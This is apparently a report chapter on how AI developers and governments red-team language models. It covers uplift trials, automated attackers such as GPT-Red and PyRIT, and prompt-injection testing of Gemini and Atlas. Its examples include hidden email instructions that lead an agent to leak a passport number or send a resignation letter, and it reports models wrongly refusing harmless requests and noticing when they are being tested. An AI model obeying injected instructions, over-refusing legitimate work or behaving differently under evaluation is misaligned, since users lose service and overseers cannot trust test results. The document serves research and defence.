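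Red-teaming in biology still broadly follows the 2023 sequence. In 2026, SecureBio tested GPT-6 Astra's abilities and then its safeguards. SecureBio did this work as an outside organisation, whereas Anthropic had organised the 2023 work itself.

### Nuclear testing with the US Department of Energy

The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Department of Energy that looks after the country's nuclear weapons, began testing Anthropic's models in April 2024. Its staff can recognise a dangerous answer that Anthropic's engineers might mistake for textbook physics, but they may struggle to tell the company what to block without revealing the secret that makes it dangerous.

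After a year of red-teaming, the NNSA had drawn up a list of indicators of worrying conversations about nuclear weapons, according to Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025). Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI* adds that the agency wrote the list at a classification level it could share with the company. Anthropic then used artificial prompts to train and test a classifier that separates worrying nuclear conversations from harmless ones, and has run it on live Claude traffic since 2025.

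The classifier was right 96% of the time in preliminary testing. That figure is hard to interpret because it doesn't separate missed dangers from false alarms, and students and engineers who ask about reactors must vastly outnumber people who want a bomb. If a classifier wrongly flagged 1% of a million harmless conversations, there would be 10,000 false alarms to review. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* notes that the tool can flag harmless conversations by mistake.

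Still, the project went further than most red-teaming reports by turning secret expertise into a safeguard in daily use. Anthropic planned to share the approach with other developers through the Frontier Model Forum.

### What government testers add

Two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), do most of the publicly known testing of this kind. CAISI, a unit of the Commerce Department, began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. Anthropic and OpenAI agreed in August 2024 to let it test their models before release, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024).

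US CAISI and UK AISI attacked Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, filters that detect and block jailbreaks, before and after the release of models such as Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes unusually generous access. The testers received early versions of the filters and a range of models, from unprotected to fully protected. They could see how the safeguards fitted together, which weaknesses Anthropic already knew about, and the scores the filters gave to each attempt. At critical times they spoke with the company every day.

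This let them develop an attack on an unprotected model and then refine it against stronger and stronger defences. They found several *universal jailbreaks*, which work on many different harmful requests. One led Anthropic to redesign part of its safeguards, because blocking only that attack would not have stopped similar ones. This is Anthropic's own account, and the company has good reason to present the partnership as a success. It also doesn't say how many weaknesses remained. But a company has little to gain from exaggerating how often outsiders get past its filters, so the findings are believable.

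In May 2026, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models* noted that these brought the total to five developers. CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. Developers often supplied versions with reduced safeguards or none, and the agreements allowed testing in classified settings with experts from across the government.

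A former federal official said in CyberScoop's *Trump postpones executive order focused on AI security* that earlier government testing had involved "a lot of hand holding" by the companies, which explained what they expected their models to do. The former official said government officials now felt ready to test models themselves.

#### Testing behind closed doors

The public has since learned much less about the results. In June 2026 administration officials told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments and to take down the May announcement, according to *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal story carried by Hindustan Times. The unit kept testing internally. A new executive order also called for a classified benchmark of cyber abilities. *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) objects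 that the director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no outsider can catch a mistake.

By October CAISI had a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and the White House planned to take on three of its senior officials (CNA, *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*). In November ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026) described a "tiny" unit that had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research.

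As with OpenAI's unnamed testers, some facts can be published without revealing the attacks: how many models were tested, what access each developer gave, and whether it fixed what the testers found. Without those facts, outsiders can't tell whether a government test was demanding or superficial.

### From expert opinion to controlled trials

An expert can tell whether a model's answer is correct, but not easily whether a beginner could use it or how far the beginner would have got without it. To find out, researchers have to give the model to some people, withhold it from others and compare the results.

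OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* describes an early trial with 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 people with student-level knowledge. Within each group, the researchers randomly chose who would get GPT-4 as well as the internet. Anthropic later ran a smaller trial, in which groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Some of them had a version of Claude without safeguards. The accounting and consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), part of a comparison of seven developers, lists Anthropic's trial and none for the other six.

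These trials tested people's ability to find information and make plans. A good plan can still fail if the person carrying it out has never worked in a laboratory.

#### A trial in a real laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which 153 people with little or no laboratory experience worked in a real laboratory for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Each worked alone on five tasks that together modelled the process of making a virus. The researchers told them what to achieve but not how. Half, chosen at random, could use only the internet, while the others also had the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

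The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks.

| | With language models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Core tasks: the researchers' assumption when planning | 40.4% | 18.8% |
| Core tasks: prediction by experts and forecasters | 27.0% | 12.0% |
| Core tasks: actual result | 5.2% | 6.6% |
| Growing cells, one of the core tasks: actual result | 68.8% | 55.3% |

Four participants with language models and five without finished the core tasks, which is not a significant difference. Almost everyone had expected the models to give a clear advantage. Participants with models lost some faith in them over the weeks, while those without became more convinced that models would have helped. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because sterile technique is easier to learn from a video.

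The models may still have helped people in the trial. So few people finished that a study of this size would have detected a doubling of the odds of success only about 36% of the time. People with models also got further, on average, in every task the researchers broke down into steps. In an analysis designed after the results were in, Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks and estimated that models made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. A huge advantage for beginners is therefore unlikely, but a moderate one is quite possible.

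The Frontier Model Forum, whose founders include all three companies that supplied the models, helped fund the trial and had a representative on its advisory board. The Forum had no authority over the design, and the researchers registered their main measure in advance, which limits how much a funder could have influenced the result.

#### Why another trial found a large effect

*LLM novice uplift on dual-use in silico biology tasks*, another study from early 2026, tested beginners on biology tasks done on a computer, some of which took up to 13 hours. Those with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without, and on three of four tests they beat experts who had only the internet. Nearly 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

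The two results are compatible because a model can answer biology questions for someone who doesn't understand the subject, but it can't do the laboratory work for them. Even on the computer tests, the models alone often did better than beginners using them, so the beginners weren't getting the best out of the models. In the laboratory, people who used the models more were no more likely to succeed at growing cells. A developer that relied on computer tests alone would overestimate the danger from beginners.

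Beginners may also be the wrong people to study. *LLMs didn't help novices build viruses*, a response to the trial on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that help for experts matters more for the worst outcomes and will come first. Hong and colleagues lend this some support by suggesting that trained scientists can spot a model's mistakes and ask better questions. But there are far fewer experts than beginners, and testing them on realistic tasks would bring a study closer to the harm it is meant to prevent.

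The models in the laboratory trial are also more than a year old. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case, because both the models and people's skill in using them will improve. Such a trial takes eight weeks and a fully equipped laboratory, so running one before every launch would be impractical. Developers will probably keep using experts and automated tests to assess individual models, and occasionally run a trial to check whether those tests still predict what people can do.

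### Rare catastrophe or common harm?

Some people think developers should put catastrophic misuse first, because one successful attack could kill an enormous number of people and any lessons from it would come too late. Others would start with harms such as bad advice to someone who is suicidal, because chatbots already cause them and developers can see from real conversations whether a fix has worked.

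Uplift trials can't settle this by themselves, because the harm a model adds also depends on how likely an attack was without it, which nobody knows. Suppose an attack would kill a million people, and a model makes it 1.4 times as likely. If the yearly chance without the model is 1 in 100,000, the model adds an average of 4 deaths a year. If the chance is 1 in 1,000, it adds 400. Someone who distrusts guesses about that chance can reasonably prefer to work on harms they can count, but they will then always favour familiar dangers over new ones, however serious the new ones are.

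US politics has favoured the national-security side of red-teaming. The Trump administration renamed the AI Safety Institute in June 2025. Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand* reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick complained at the time of "censorship and regulations" under the guise of national security. The renamed unit would concentrate on cyber, biological and chemical risks. Testing for self-harm or harassment has no comparable official sponsor in the United States.

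OpenAI's account of GPT-6 Astra shows a similar imbalance, naming outside specialists for biology and cyberattacks but none for self-harm. This is evidence that self-harm testing gets less outside scrutiny, but not necessarily less money, since developers don't publish what they spend on either kind of testing. National-security testing doesn't look well funded, since experts quoted in the Wall Street Journal story called CAISI underfinanced compared with similar bodies abroad.

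Merging the two kinds of testing would free up little expertise, because a virologist can't take over from a specialist in suicide prevention. But both kinds of testing compete for time before a launch and for the engineers who build filters. National-security testing has an advantage in that competition because failing to meet its threshold can delay a release, while a poor score on eating disorders usually doesn't. Developers could even this out by setting launch thresholds for the worst content harms too.

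Separate teams can also all miss the same harm. For example, someone who uses a model to break into a former partner's phone does too little damage to count as a national-security threat, and a content grader may not recognise the code as an attack.

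## Generating attacks automatically

Content teams and national-security teams now use programs to write attacks, because a person can write only so many in a day. Many of these programs follow a loop that Perez and colleagues described at DeepMind in 2022. An attacker model writes an input, *x*, and the target model answers with a reply, *y*. A grader then gives the exchange a score, *r*(*x*, *y*). For the library's chatbot, *x* might be a question about the butler, *y* the chatbot's answer, and *r* the estimated probability that the answer gives away the murderer.

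### From simple prompting to reinforcement learning

In its main experiment, DeepMind attacked a chatbot built on Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters. Gopher also wrote the attacks. To grade the chatbot's replies, the researchers trained a smaller version of Gopher to recognise offensive ones, using the conversations in which Xu and colleagues' crowdworkers had goaded a chatbot.

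The simplest method needed no extra training. The researchers gave Gopher the beginning of a numbered list of questions to ask someone, and let it continue until they had 500,000 different questions. Only 3.7% drew an offensive reply, but that was still 18,444 failures. The study by Ganguli and colleagues had just over twice as many attacks in total, including the unsuccessful ones.

The researchers then put five of the generated questions at the top of the list as examples, favouring ones that had worked. The chance of picking a question was proportional to e¹⁰ʳ, where r was its score, so a question scoring 0.9 was about 3,000 times as likely to appear as one scoring 0.1. The new questions succeeded more often and were about as varied. Training Gopher further on the successful questions gave a similar success rate but less variety.

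The most effective method was reinforcement learning, in which the attacker tries out questions and is trained to write more of the kind that earn a high reward. The reward was −log(1 − *r*), where *r* is the grader's estimate of the probability that the reply is offensive. It is about 0.7 when *r* = 0.5 and 4.6 when *r* = 0.99. The best attacker drew offensive replies more than 40% of the time. However, 78% of its questions contained the word "invisible", because asking the chatbot what it would do if nobody could see it drew offensive replies and so earned a high reward.

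That attacker had only a weak constraint on how far it could drift from its starting point. With a stronger constraint, the questions were about as varied and effective as those the crowdworkers wrote.

### Why rewarding success leads to repetition

Suppose an attacker has found one question that gets a spoiler from the library's chatbot 60% of the time and ten others that each work 40% of the time. If it uses all 11 equally, its average success rate is about 42%. If it asks only the best one, the average is 60%. The hundredth copy of that question earns as much reward as the first, so training pushes the attacker towards repeating it, even though the library learns nothing from the repeats.

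Casper and colleagues saw the same thing when they removed their attacker's reward for variety. Simple prompting has the opposite weakness, because it doesn't select for attacks that work. OpenAI says earlier automated attackers tended either to repeat known strategies or to produce new attacks that failed.

### Rewarding difference as well as success

In *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024) first collected many different goals, then trained an attacker to achieve them. A language model wrote some of the goals and produced others by rewriting requests from Anthropic's crowdworkers. Each goal came with a sample attack and a yes-or-no question for the grader, such as whether the reply encouraged the user to exercise every day.

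The attacker then made a series of attempts at each goal. Its reward for an attempt was a product of four terms:

R = success × closeness to the sample × difference from earlier attempts × length

*Success* is the grader's estimate of the probability that the reply met the goal. When the goal was unsafe content, the researchers averaged this estimate with a score from OpenAI's moderation tool, which applies one general policy to everything.

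*Closeness to the sample* applies only to the first attempt in a series. The samples differ from goal to goal, so an attacker that stays close to them can't use the same attack for every goal.

*Difference*, which applies to later attempts, is 1 minus the similarity between the new attack and the earlier attempt most like it. In the full version of the method, the researchers represented each attack as a list of numbers and removed the part that reflected its goal, to compare only style. *Length* penalises padding, because adding irrelevant text is an easy way to make an attack look different.

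Multiplying the terms stops the attacker from neglecting any of them. If the other terms are 1, an attack that scores 0.9 for success but 0.1 for difference gets a reward of 0.09, while one that scores 0.6 on both gets 0.36. Adding the two scores would give 1.0 and 1.2, a much weaker incentive to try something new.

The researchers tested the method on GPT-4 Turbo, using smaller attacker models. The table gives the results for unsafe content, averaged over ten attempts per goal. A score of zero on the measures of variety means that the attacks were identical.

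| Method | Overall variety | Variety of style | Success rate by the moderation tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting with one sample | 0.24 | 0.67 | 1% |
| Reinforcement learning for success alone | 0.02 | 0.05 | 96% |
| Adding varied goals and closeness to the sample | 0.11 | 0.31 | 89% |
| Full method, also rewarding difference in style | 0.14 | 0.48 | 79% |

The full method's attacks succeeded 17 percentage points less often but were far more varied. However, the moderation tool counts any unsafe reply as a success. When Beutel and colleagues checked whether the reply met the goal the attacker had been given, success fell to 3% for the attackers that made a series of attempts and 15% for the simpler version. The attackers had mostly learned to produce replies that the tool would count, regardless of their goals. A developer that wanted to test hundreds of different harms would therefore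 have tested far fewer. Results also varied a lot between training runs.

The method worked better for prompt injection, where the goals ranged from adding a link to answering in a particular style. No general classifier can recognise success at all of these, so the yes-or-no question was the only test of success and the attacker couldn't ignore it. The full method succeeded 35% of the time, compared with 2% for prompting.

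### How the loop became a tool

Microsoft's PyRIT and NVIDIA's garak let other people run attacks like these. *PyRIT* (2024) explains that Microsoft's AI Red Team developed its tool while testing products, including the Copilots and the Phi-3 models. To test the library's chatbot, an operator would connect it to PyRIT, state the objective, and choose an attack strategy and a scorer, which could be a language model or a simple rule. In a multi-turn strategy, an attacker model reads each reply before writing the next message. PyRIT can also convert messages into other forms, such as speech or pictures. The operator gets back the conversations and their scores.

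NVIDIA's garak works more like a scanner. *garak* (2024) compares it to Nmap, a program that finds devices on a network by sending messages and analysing the responses. The operator names the model to test and chooses from a library of *probes*, which send prompts. *Generators* connect garak to the model, *buffs* alter the prompts, and *detectors* check the replies for signs of failure. The *harness* runs the sequence and matches each probe with suitable detectors. The results show which probes drew bad replies. The designers intended the tool for both specialists who want to explore a model and security teams with little experience of AI.

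Automation also lets a red team repeat an attack often enough to estimate how frequently it works, as Bullwinkel and colleagues point out. If a fault appears in 1% of replies, a person who tries ten times has about a 90% chance of missing it, while a program that tries 500 times has less than a 1% chance of doing so.

Both tools still require some expertise. Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers (2026), in *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era*, complain that PyRIT users have to know which attacks suit which target and how to combine them. They make a similar complaint about garak and Promptfoo, another widely used tool. All three work for Dreadnode, which offers a rival product, but Dheekonda helped build PyRIT.

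### Do programs find more than people?

DeepMind's experiment was an early sign that people and programs find different faults. Of the 100 phrases most closely linked to offensive replies, 37 did not appear in the crowdworkers' data. The crowdworkers were also blunter, with 36% of their opening questions themselves offensive, compared with 2.3% for simple prompting and at most 19% for reinforcement learning.

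*The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) made a much larger comparison, using 214,271 attempts by 1,674 people on Crucible, Dreadnode's free website of security puzzles. In many of the 30 puzzles, the player had to get a language model to reveal something it was protecting, such as a secret string of characters. Others involved steering what the model wrote or getting around resource limits. People solved a puzzle 69.5% of the time when they used a program for at least part of their work on it, compared with 47.6% when they worked only by hand.

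The researchers had to infer who was using a program. They began with rules, such as treating more than 40 messages within a minute as automated, and trained a classifier to find less obvious cases. Two language models then reviewed the sessions that were likely automated, and a session counted as automated if either model classified it that way. The researchers say they probably labelled some manual sessions as automated.

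A bigger problem is that the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the method from the effect of persistence. Automated sessions averaged 472.5 attempts and manual ones 8. Someone who tried a puzzle a few times and left would normally count as a failure for manual work. People who can write an attack program may also be better attackers. And in 54% of the automated cases, the person had also worked by hand. These hybrid cases succeeded 63.1% of the time, compared with 76.9% for the purely automated ones.

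Mulla and colleagues also point out that people don't write a program for a puzzle that takes five minutes, which makes their speed figures hard to use. They report that successful manual solutions were 5.2 times as fast as automated ones, but their medians of 1.5 minutes for manual solutions and 11.6 for automated ones would make that nearly 8 times. The study shows that automation often accompanies success. To find out how much of that success automation causes, researchers would need to randomly assign people to work by hand or with a program, and give everyone the same amount of time.

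Even then, it would be hard to choose a fair measure. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) notes that open competitions attract many beginners, who lower the human average. A program may also make thousands of attempts in the time a person needs for one, so comparing success per attempt penalises the program for failed attempts that take it very little time.

### Agents that plan their own attacks

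The attackers that DeepMind trained wrote one question at a time. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) describes a move towards agents that plan, remember earlier attempts and use other software.

In *AutoRISE* (Gautam, Bahramali and Atluri, 2026), an agent revises the attack strategy itself by editing a program that produces attacks. A fixed test scores the attacks, and the agent uses the results to edit the program again. It can therefore add a new step to the strategy, which a system that only rewrites prompts can't easily do. On models the researchers had kept out of development, AutoRISE's average success rate was 17 percentage points higher than the best existing method's.

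The operator tells Dreadnode's agent in ordinary language what to test, and the agent chooses the attacks, runs them and writes a report. In a trial on Meta's Llama Scout model, it ran 674 attacks covering 68 goals in about three hours, and the operator wrote no code.

Dheekonda and colleagues report 573 "findings", an attack success rate of 85%. But they count only 401 attacks as full successes and 20 as partial ones, so at least 152 of the findings must be attacks that the model refused. Counting only full successes lowers the rate to 59.5%. The same language model wrote the attacks and graded the replies, and the researchers did not test whether their agent chooses attacks as well as an expert would.

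#### OpenAI's GPT-Red

OpenAI has gone furthest in training an agent to attack. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker that specialises in prompt injection and learns through *self-play*, training at the same time as its targets. GPT-Red earns rewards for successful attacks, while the targets earn rewards for resisting them and completing their tasks. GPT-Red can try drafts on a target and revise them before submitting one. It may change only material that an outsider could plausibly control, such as a single search result, and automatic checks reject attacks that break this rule.

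In early experiments with a single target, the attacker again began to repeat itself. Training it against many targets with different strengths reduced the problem, because no single trick worked on all of them. Beutel and colleagues had added a term to the reward to encourage variety, whereas here much of the variety came from the targets.

GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios from a 2025 prompt-injection competition, compared with 13% for human red-teamers, according to SiliconANGLE (2026) and The Decoder's *OpenAI is now using AI to attack its own AI*. Some of the gap comes from testing attacks on the target first. GPT-5.5, which had no special training as an attacker, did about as well as the people when it wrote a single untested attack, and significantly better when it could try out drafts. The human figure may also include many beginners, because the competition was public.

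Wallace and colleagues caution that people may still find scenarios or kinds of attack that GPT-Red would not. They also gave it less training on images, long conversations and jailbreaks that produce forbidden content. Its results therefore provide little evidence about the work of a trust-and-safety team, which depends heavily on long conversations and such jailbreaks.

OpenAI now uses trained attackers as part of its regular development. Since GPT-5.2, it has included attacks from GPT-Red or its predecessors in the training of its main models. It has also used an automated attacker to look for prompt injections that work on its Atlas browser.

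### What became cheaper, broader and easier

The cost of one more attack has fallen sharply. Each attack by Anthropic's crowdworkers cost at least $1.50 in 2022, and at that rate DeepMind's 500,000 questions would have cost at least $750,000. But building a strong attacker can be very expensive. Training GPT-Red took roughly as much computing as the final training stage of a recent GPT-5 model, an expense few other developers could afford.

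Coverage has also grown, though less than the number of attacks suggests. Half a million questions leave many harms untested when most of them are ordinary ways to start a chat, and Beutel and colleagues' attackers produced attacks that mostly didn't match the varied goals they were given. Programs have a clearer advantage over people in repeating an attack and trying small changes to it.

An operator also needs less skill to start a test. With Dreadnode's agent, someone who can't write code can launch hundreds of attacks in an afternoon. Judging the results takes as much skill as before, and there are many more of them. Someone who accepted the 85% figure for Llama Scout without checking the refusals would have badly misread the test.

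### What people still have to decide

People still supply most of the goals. Beutel and colleagues' attackers worked on requests that Anthropic's crowdworkers had thought of years earlier, so the set lacked any subject those workers had neglected. A language model can suggest more goals, but someone has to check that they make sense. Gopher included gnomes when Perez and colleagues had it list groups of people that the chatbot might insult.

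People also decide what counts as harm, and changing that definition changes what the same loop finds. DeepMind's researchers replaced the offensiveness grader with a check for 13 consecutive words from the training data, and found 1,709 replies that leaked training data. With a check for phone numbers and a new set of 100,000 questions, they found 3,206 replies that gave one out. The offensiveness grader would have missed a polite reply that gave out someone's private number.

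More capable attackers still need people to define what counts as a failure. OpenAI's researchers asked GPT-Red to attack an AI agent that ran a vending-machine business in their office. The researchers chose three objectives for it, including getting the agent to sell an expensive item for 50 cents, so GPT-Red did not have to work out which outcomes would be harmful. It achieved all three after practising in a simulation.

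*Effective Automation to Support the Human Infrastructure in AI Red Teaming* (2025) points out that the field still has no standard way to measure success. It argues that automation should support human judgement instead of replacing it, and should leave testers room to develop their skills. Someone who has only read a program's scores may struggle to notice a harm that the grader was not designed to catch.

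## Rerunning attacks on every new version

Developers keep changing a chatbot after a red team has tested it. They may retrain the model, rewrite the system prompt, adjust a filter or connect a new tool, and any of these changes can bring back a fault they had already fixed. Bringing the testers back each time would be slow and expensive. Ahmad and colleagues cite the expense as a reason to turn testers' findings into automated tests, which OpenAI can repeat quickly and cheaply.

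### From one finding to a stored test

Suppose a tester asks a library's chatbot which characters return in a novel's sequel, and the chatbot gives away the murderer by leaving one suspect off the list. The library wants to check after every update whether the same question still makes the chatbot reveal the murderer.

Staff first have to reproduce the fault. A language model's output is partly random, so the same question may produce a spoiler once and a refusal the next time. The staff therefore ask the question 100 times with the same model version, system prompt and earlier messages, and 30 replies give away the ending. If they had asked only once, they would probably have seen nothing wrong and closed the report. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 22 people, mostly academics, who build or reuse collections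 of attacks. Some were unsure whether to count an attack that worked in one run but not in the next.

The staff then write variants of the original question, because a chatbot tested only on that question could pass by learning to avoid that one sequel. They need variants with other books, other languages and conversations that reach the sequel in several steps. OpenAI did something similar for its image generator DALL-E 3, giving GPT-4 testers' prompts as examples and having it write many more. But a long list of variants can still be repetitive. One person interviewed by Alvarado Garcia and colleagues had used a popular dataset of more than 100 harmful actions and found that most were rewordings of one another.

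The test also needs a grader that can recognise indirect spoilers, such as a language model that judges whether a reader could work out the murderer from the reply. For DALL-E 3, a language model writes the request that DALL-E 3 turns into a picture, and OpenAI used a GPT-4 classifier to check whether that model had refused forbidden requests or rewritten them enough. This meant OpenAI didn't have to judge any pictures, but the check could miss a harmless-sounding request that produces a worrying picture, like the trampoline request that Microsoft's testers found.

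The pass mark depends on how serious the harm is. A library might accept spoilers in 1% of replies, while a developer might not accept even one reply with usable instructions for a weapon. The mark also has to allow for chance. If one version fails on 10 of 500 attempts and the next fails on 14, the second version may be no worse.

A chatbot can pass a test set that contains only attacks by refusing everything, so the set needs harmless questions too. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, from April 2026, says that the Muse Spark model wrongly refused 11.0% of harmless cybersecurity requests, and that the default version of the Meta AI app, which adds further safeguards, wrongly refused 30.3%. For content harms, Meta says it set internal thresholds after looking at competing products, and that Meta AI met them before release. Meta publishes neither the thresholds nor the scores,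 so readers can't tell how demanding the thresholds were.

### When to run the tests

Meta tested Muse Spark at regular intervals, including both *checkpoints* (copies of the model saved during training) and versions it was considering for launch. Early results leave more time to change the training. Meta warns that its results for the Meta AI app describe the app's behaviour only around the time of launch, because the company updates the system often. Tools such as garak and Promptfoo can automate the reruns.

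A new use for a model can matter as much as a new model. Prompt injection succeeded against Muse Spark in 11.7% of attempts on one public test. Most of these tests assumed a multi-step attack using people's connected tools, which Meta AI could not yet carry out, so Meta treated the result as a baseline for future products. According to Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report*, the company then offered the next version to outside developers, who could connect it to tools. Prompt injection, which had been a mostly theoretical weakness, could now affect those developers' customers.

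Developers don't always rerun every test on a new version. For Muse Spark Contemplating, which coordinates several agents and reasons for longer, Meta reported only the tests it considered most relevant to the new version. Rerunning only some tests saves time, but it relies on staff guessing correctly which old faults a change might bring back.

### How much a clean result proves

Suppose the library reruns 1,000 stored attacks and all of them fail. The true success rate may still be above zero. If each attack independently succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that all 1,000 fail is (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰. This equals 5% when *p* is about 0.3%, which is the 95% upper bound on the success rate. A higher rate would have produced at least one success more than 95% of the time.

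The bound applies only to attacks like those in the set, and it assumes their results are independent. Suppose the 1,000 attacks are 20 ideas with 50 wordings each, and all the wordings of an idea succeed or fail together. The set then has only 20 independent results, and the upper bound rises to about 14%.

An attack that rarely works can still succeed if it is repeated enough. If it works 1% of the time, the chance of at least one success in 100 independent tries is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. If it works 0.3% of the time, the chance is still about 26%. Few readers would ask for a spoiler 100 times, but a program can do so in minutes unless the library limits requests or suspends the account.

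### Google's cycle for Gemini

Google DeepMind has run prompt-injection attacks on successive versions of Gemini since early 2024. The team found its first successful attacks by hand but couldn't keep up with new models that way, according to *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025).

In a typical test, a user asks Gemini to summarise the latest email, which contains hidden instructions to send the user's passport number to the attacker. The attack succeeds only if Gemini calls the email tool with the attacker's address and the correct number; just writing out the command doesn't count. Grading therefore requires very little interpretation, unlike deciding whether a story is hateful.

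The researchers searched for attacks in three main ways. One method kept a branching set of drafts and developed the most promising. Another paired a model that wrote attacks with one that criticised them, and a third added random text to a simple instruction. The researchers developed each attack on one set of invented conversations and tested it on another, so it had to work against many users whose private information had not been used to develop it.

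Google trained Gemini 2.5 on successful attacks paired with replies that ignored the hidden instructions and did what the user had asked. It also used reinforcement learning. The training included the email tool but left out the calendar tool, to test whether the model's resistance would carry over. Google then tested the model with stored attacks developed against Gemini 2.0 and new attacks developed against Gemini 2.5 itself.

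| Test, with attack success rates | Gemini 2.0 | Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,799 stored prompts developed against Gemini 2.0 | 92% | 18% |
| Email, attacks developed for each version: branching drafts | 99.8% | 53.6% |
| Email: writer and critic | 66.2% | 40.8% |
| Email: random text | 74.8% | 4.2% |
| Calendar, attacks developed for each version: branching drafts | 100% | 94.6% |
| Calendar: writer and critic | 96.8% | 59.6% |
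| Calendar: random text | 98.6% | 0% |

The stored attacks made Gemini 2.5 look much safer than it was. *Adaptive* attacks are designed for the current target or defence, and one of them still worked 94.6% of the time. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they would have overestimated the model's resistance without adaptive attacks.

The two kinds of result aren't strictly comparable, because the stored prompts covered five tools and three kinds of private information, while each figure for the new attacks is the best that one method achieved with one tool and one kind of information. But a real attacker would also use the best attack available, and finding a highly successful one against Gemini 2.0 had cost less than $10.

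The training clearly helped, cutting the attacks' success rate by an average of 47 percentage points across the six comparisons. Attacks using random text almost stopped working. But Shi and colleagues trained and tested Gemini with the same attack methods, so a new method might work better. They also attacked the model without the other safeguards in Google's products. When they added a written warning not to reveal private information, the 94.6% success rate fell to 6.2%. That warning would be a nuisance in a real product, since people sometimes want an assistant to share private information, such as sending their passport number to a hotel.

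*The Attacker Moves Second* found that most of the published defences it examined failed against adaptive attacks, although they had looked strong in their original tests.

### OpenAI's cycle for Atlas

OpenAI relies more on a continuing search than on a fixed set of attacks. Its ChatGPT Atlas browser includes an agent that can click and type for the user. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes how an automated attacker found a new class of attacks on this agent. In its example, the attacker plants an email with hidden instructions in the user's inbox. When the user later asks the agent to write an out-of-office reply, the agent instead sends the chief executive a letter of resignation.

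When the attacker finds a new class of attacks, OpenAI trains the agent against it, concentrating on the cases where the agent fails. Staff also study the records of successful attacks to see whether monitoring, better instructions or another safeguard could have stopped them. OpenAI can add techniques it sees real attackers using to this process. By December 2025, it had sent all Atlas users a retrained model with stronger safeguards around it.

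This approach deals with stale attacks because the attacker keeps looking for new ones. But it makes scores harder to compare over time. If attacks succeed more often this month, the agent may be weaker or the attacker may be better. A fixed set of attacks would help show which. OpenAI gives no success rates from before and after the update, so outsiders can't tell how much it helped. The company continued this approach in 2026 with GPT-Red.

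OpenAI doesn't expect the cycle to end, because it considers prompt injection "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". It compares the problem to online scams. Nolan (2025) reported in *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas* that experts called the risks "a feature not a bug". Google's tests suggest this is because models don't reliably separate a user's instructions from the material they are reading. Shi and colleagues found that models better at following instructions were sometimes easier to attack. Developers can't simply remove the ability to follow instructions, because assistants need it to work.

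### Graders that miscount successes

Google could check for an exact tool call, but most tests for harmful content depend on judgement. Wan and colleagues compared eight graders on 1,040 replies. All eight agreed on 928 of them, but 918 of those were replies they judged to be failed attacks. They disagreed on 39 of the 48 replies that the first author had labelled as successful attacks.

Agreement is therefore a poor measure of a grader when most attacks fail. A grader that marked every reply as a failed attack would have matched the first author's labels 95% of the time and caught no successful attacks.

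An overall success rate can also be close to correct only because errors cancel out. OpenAI's moderation tool missed 35 of the 48 successful attacks and wrongly counted 45 other replies as successes. Its success rate was 5.6%, close to the first author's 4.6%, but a team that used the tool to choose what to fix would have worked mostly on replies that weren't successful attacks.

Even the cutoff for counting an attack as successful can decide whether a model passes. One grader scored the replies from 1 to 5. The attack success rate was 4.6% when scores of 3 or more counted as successes, and 1.3% when only scores of 5 did. If the limit were 2%, the model would pass only with the cutoff at 5.

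One person labelled the replies and couldn't check every factual claim, so the labels are an imperfect standard. Wan and colleagues recommend checking a grader against a small labelled sample and reporting its version, instructions and cutoff. A developer that reruns tests for years should also save the old replies. When it changes the grader, it can regrade them to see whether an apparent improvement came from the model or the new grader.

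### Models that notice they are being tested

A model may behave better in a test because it recognises that it is being tested. Meta used a classifier to look for signs in Muse Spark's written reasoning that the model suspected a test. The tests covered behaviour such as honesty and following the right instructions. Meta's summary reports suspicion in 19.8% of samples on public tests and 2.0% on internal ones, but its detailed section gives 17.6% and 1.0%. The table of individual tests supports the second pair of figures if each test is weighted equally.

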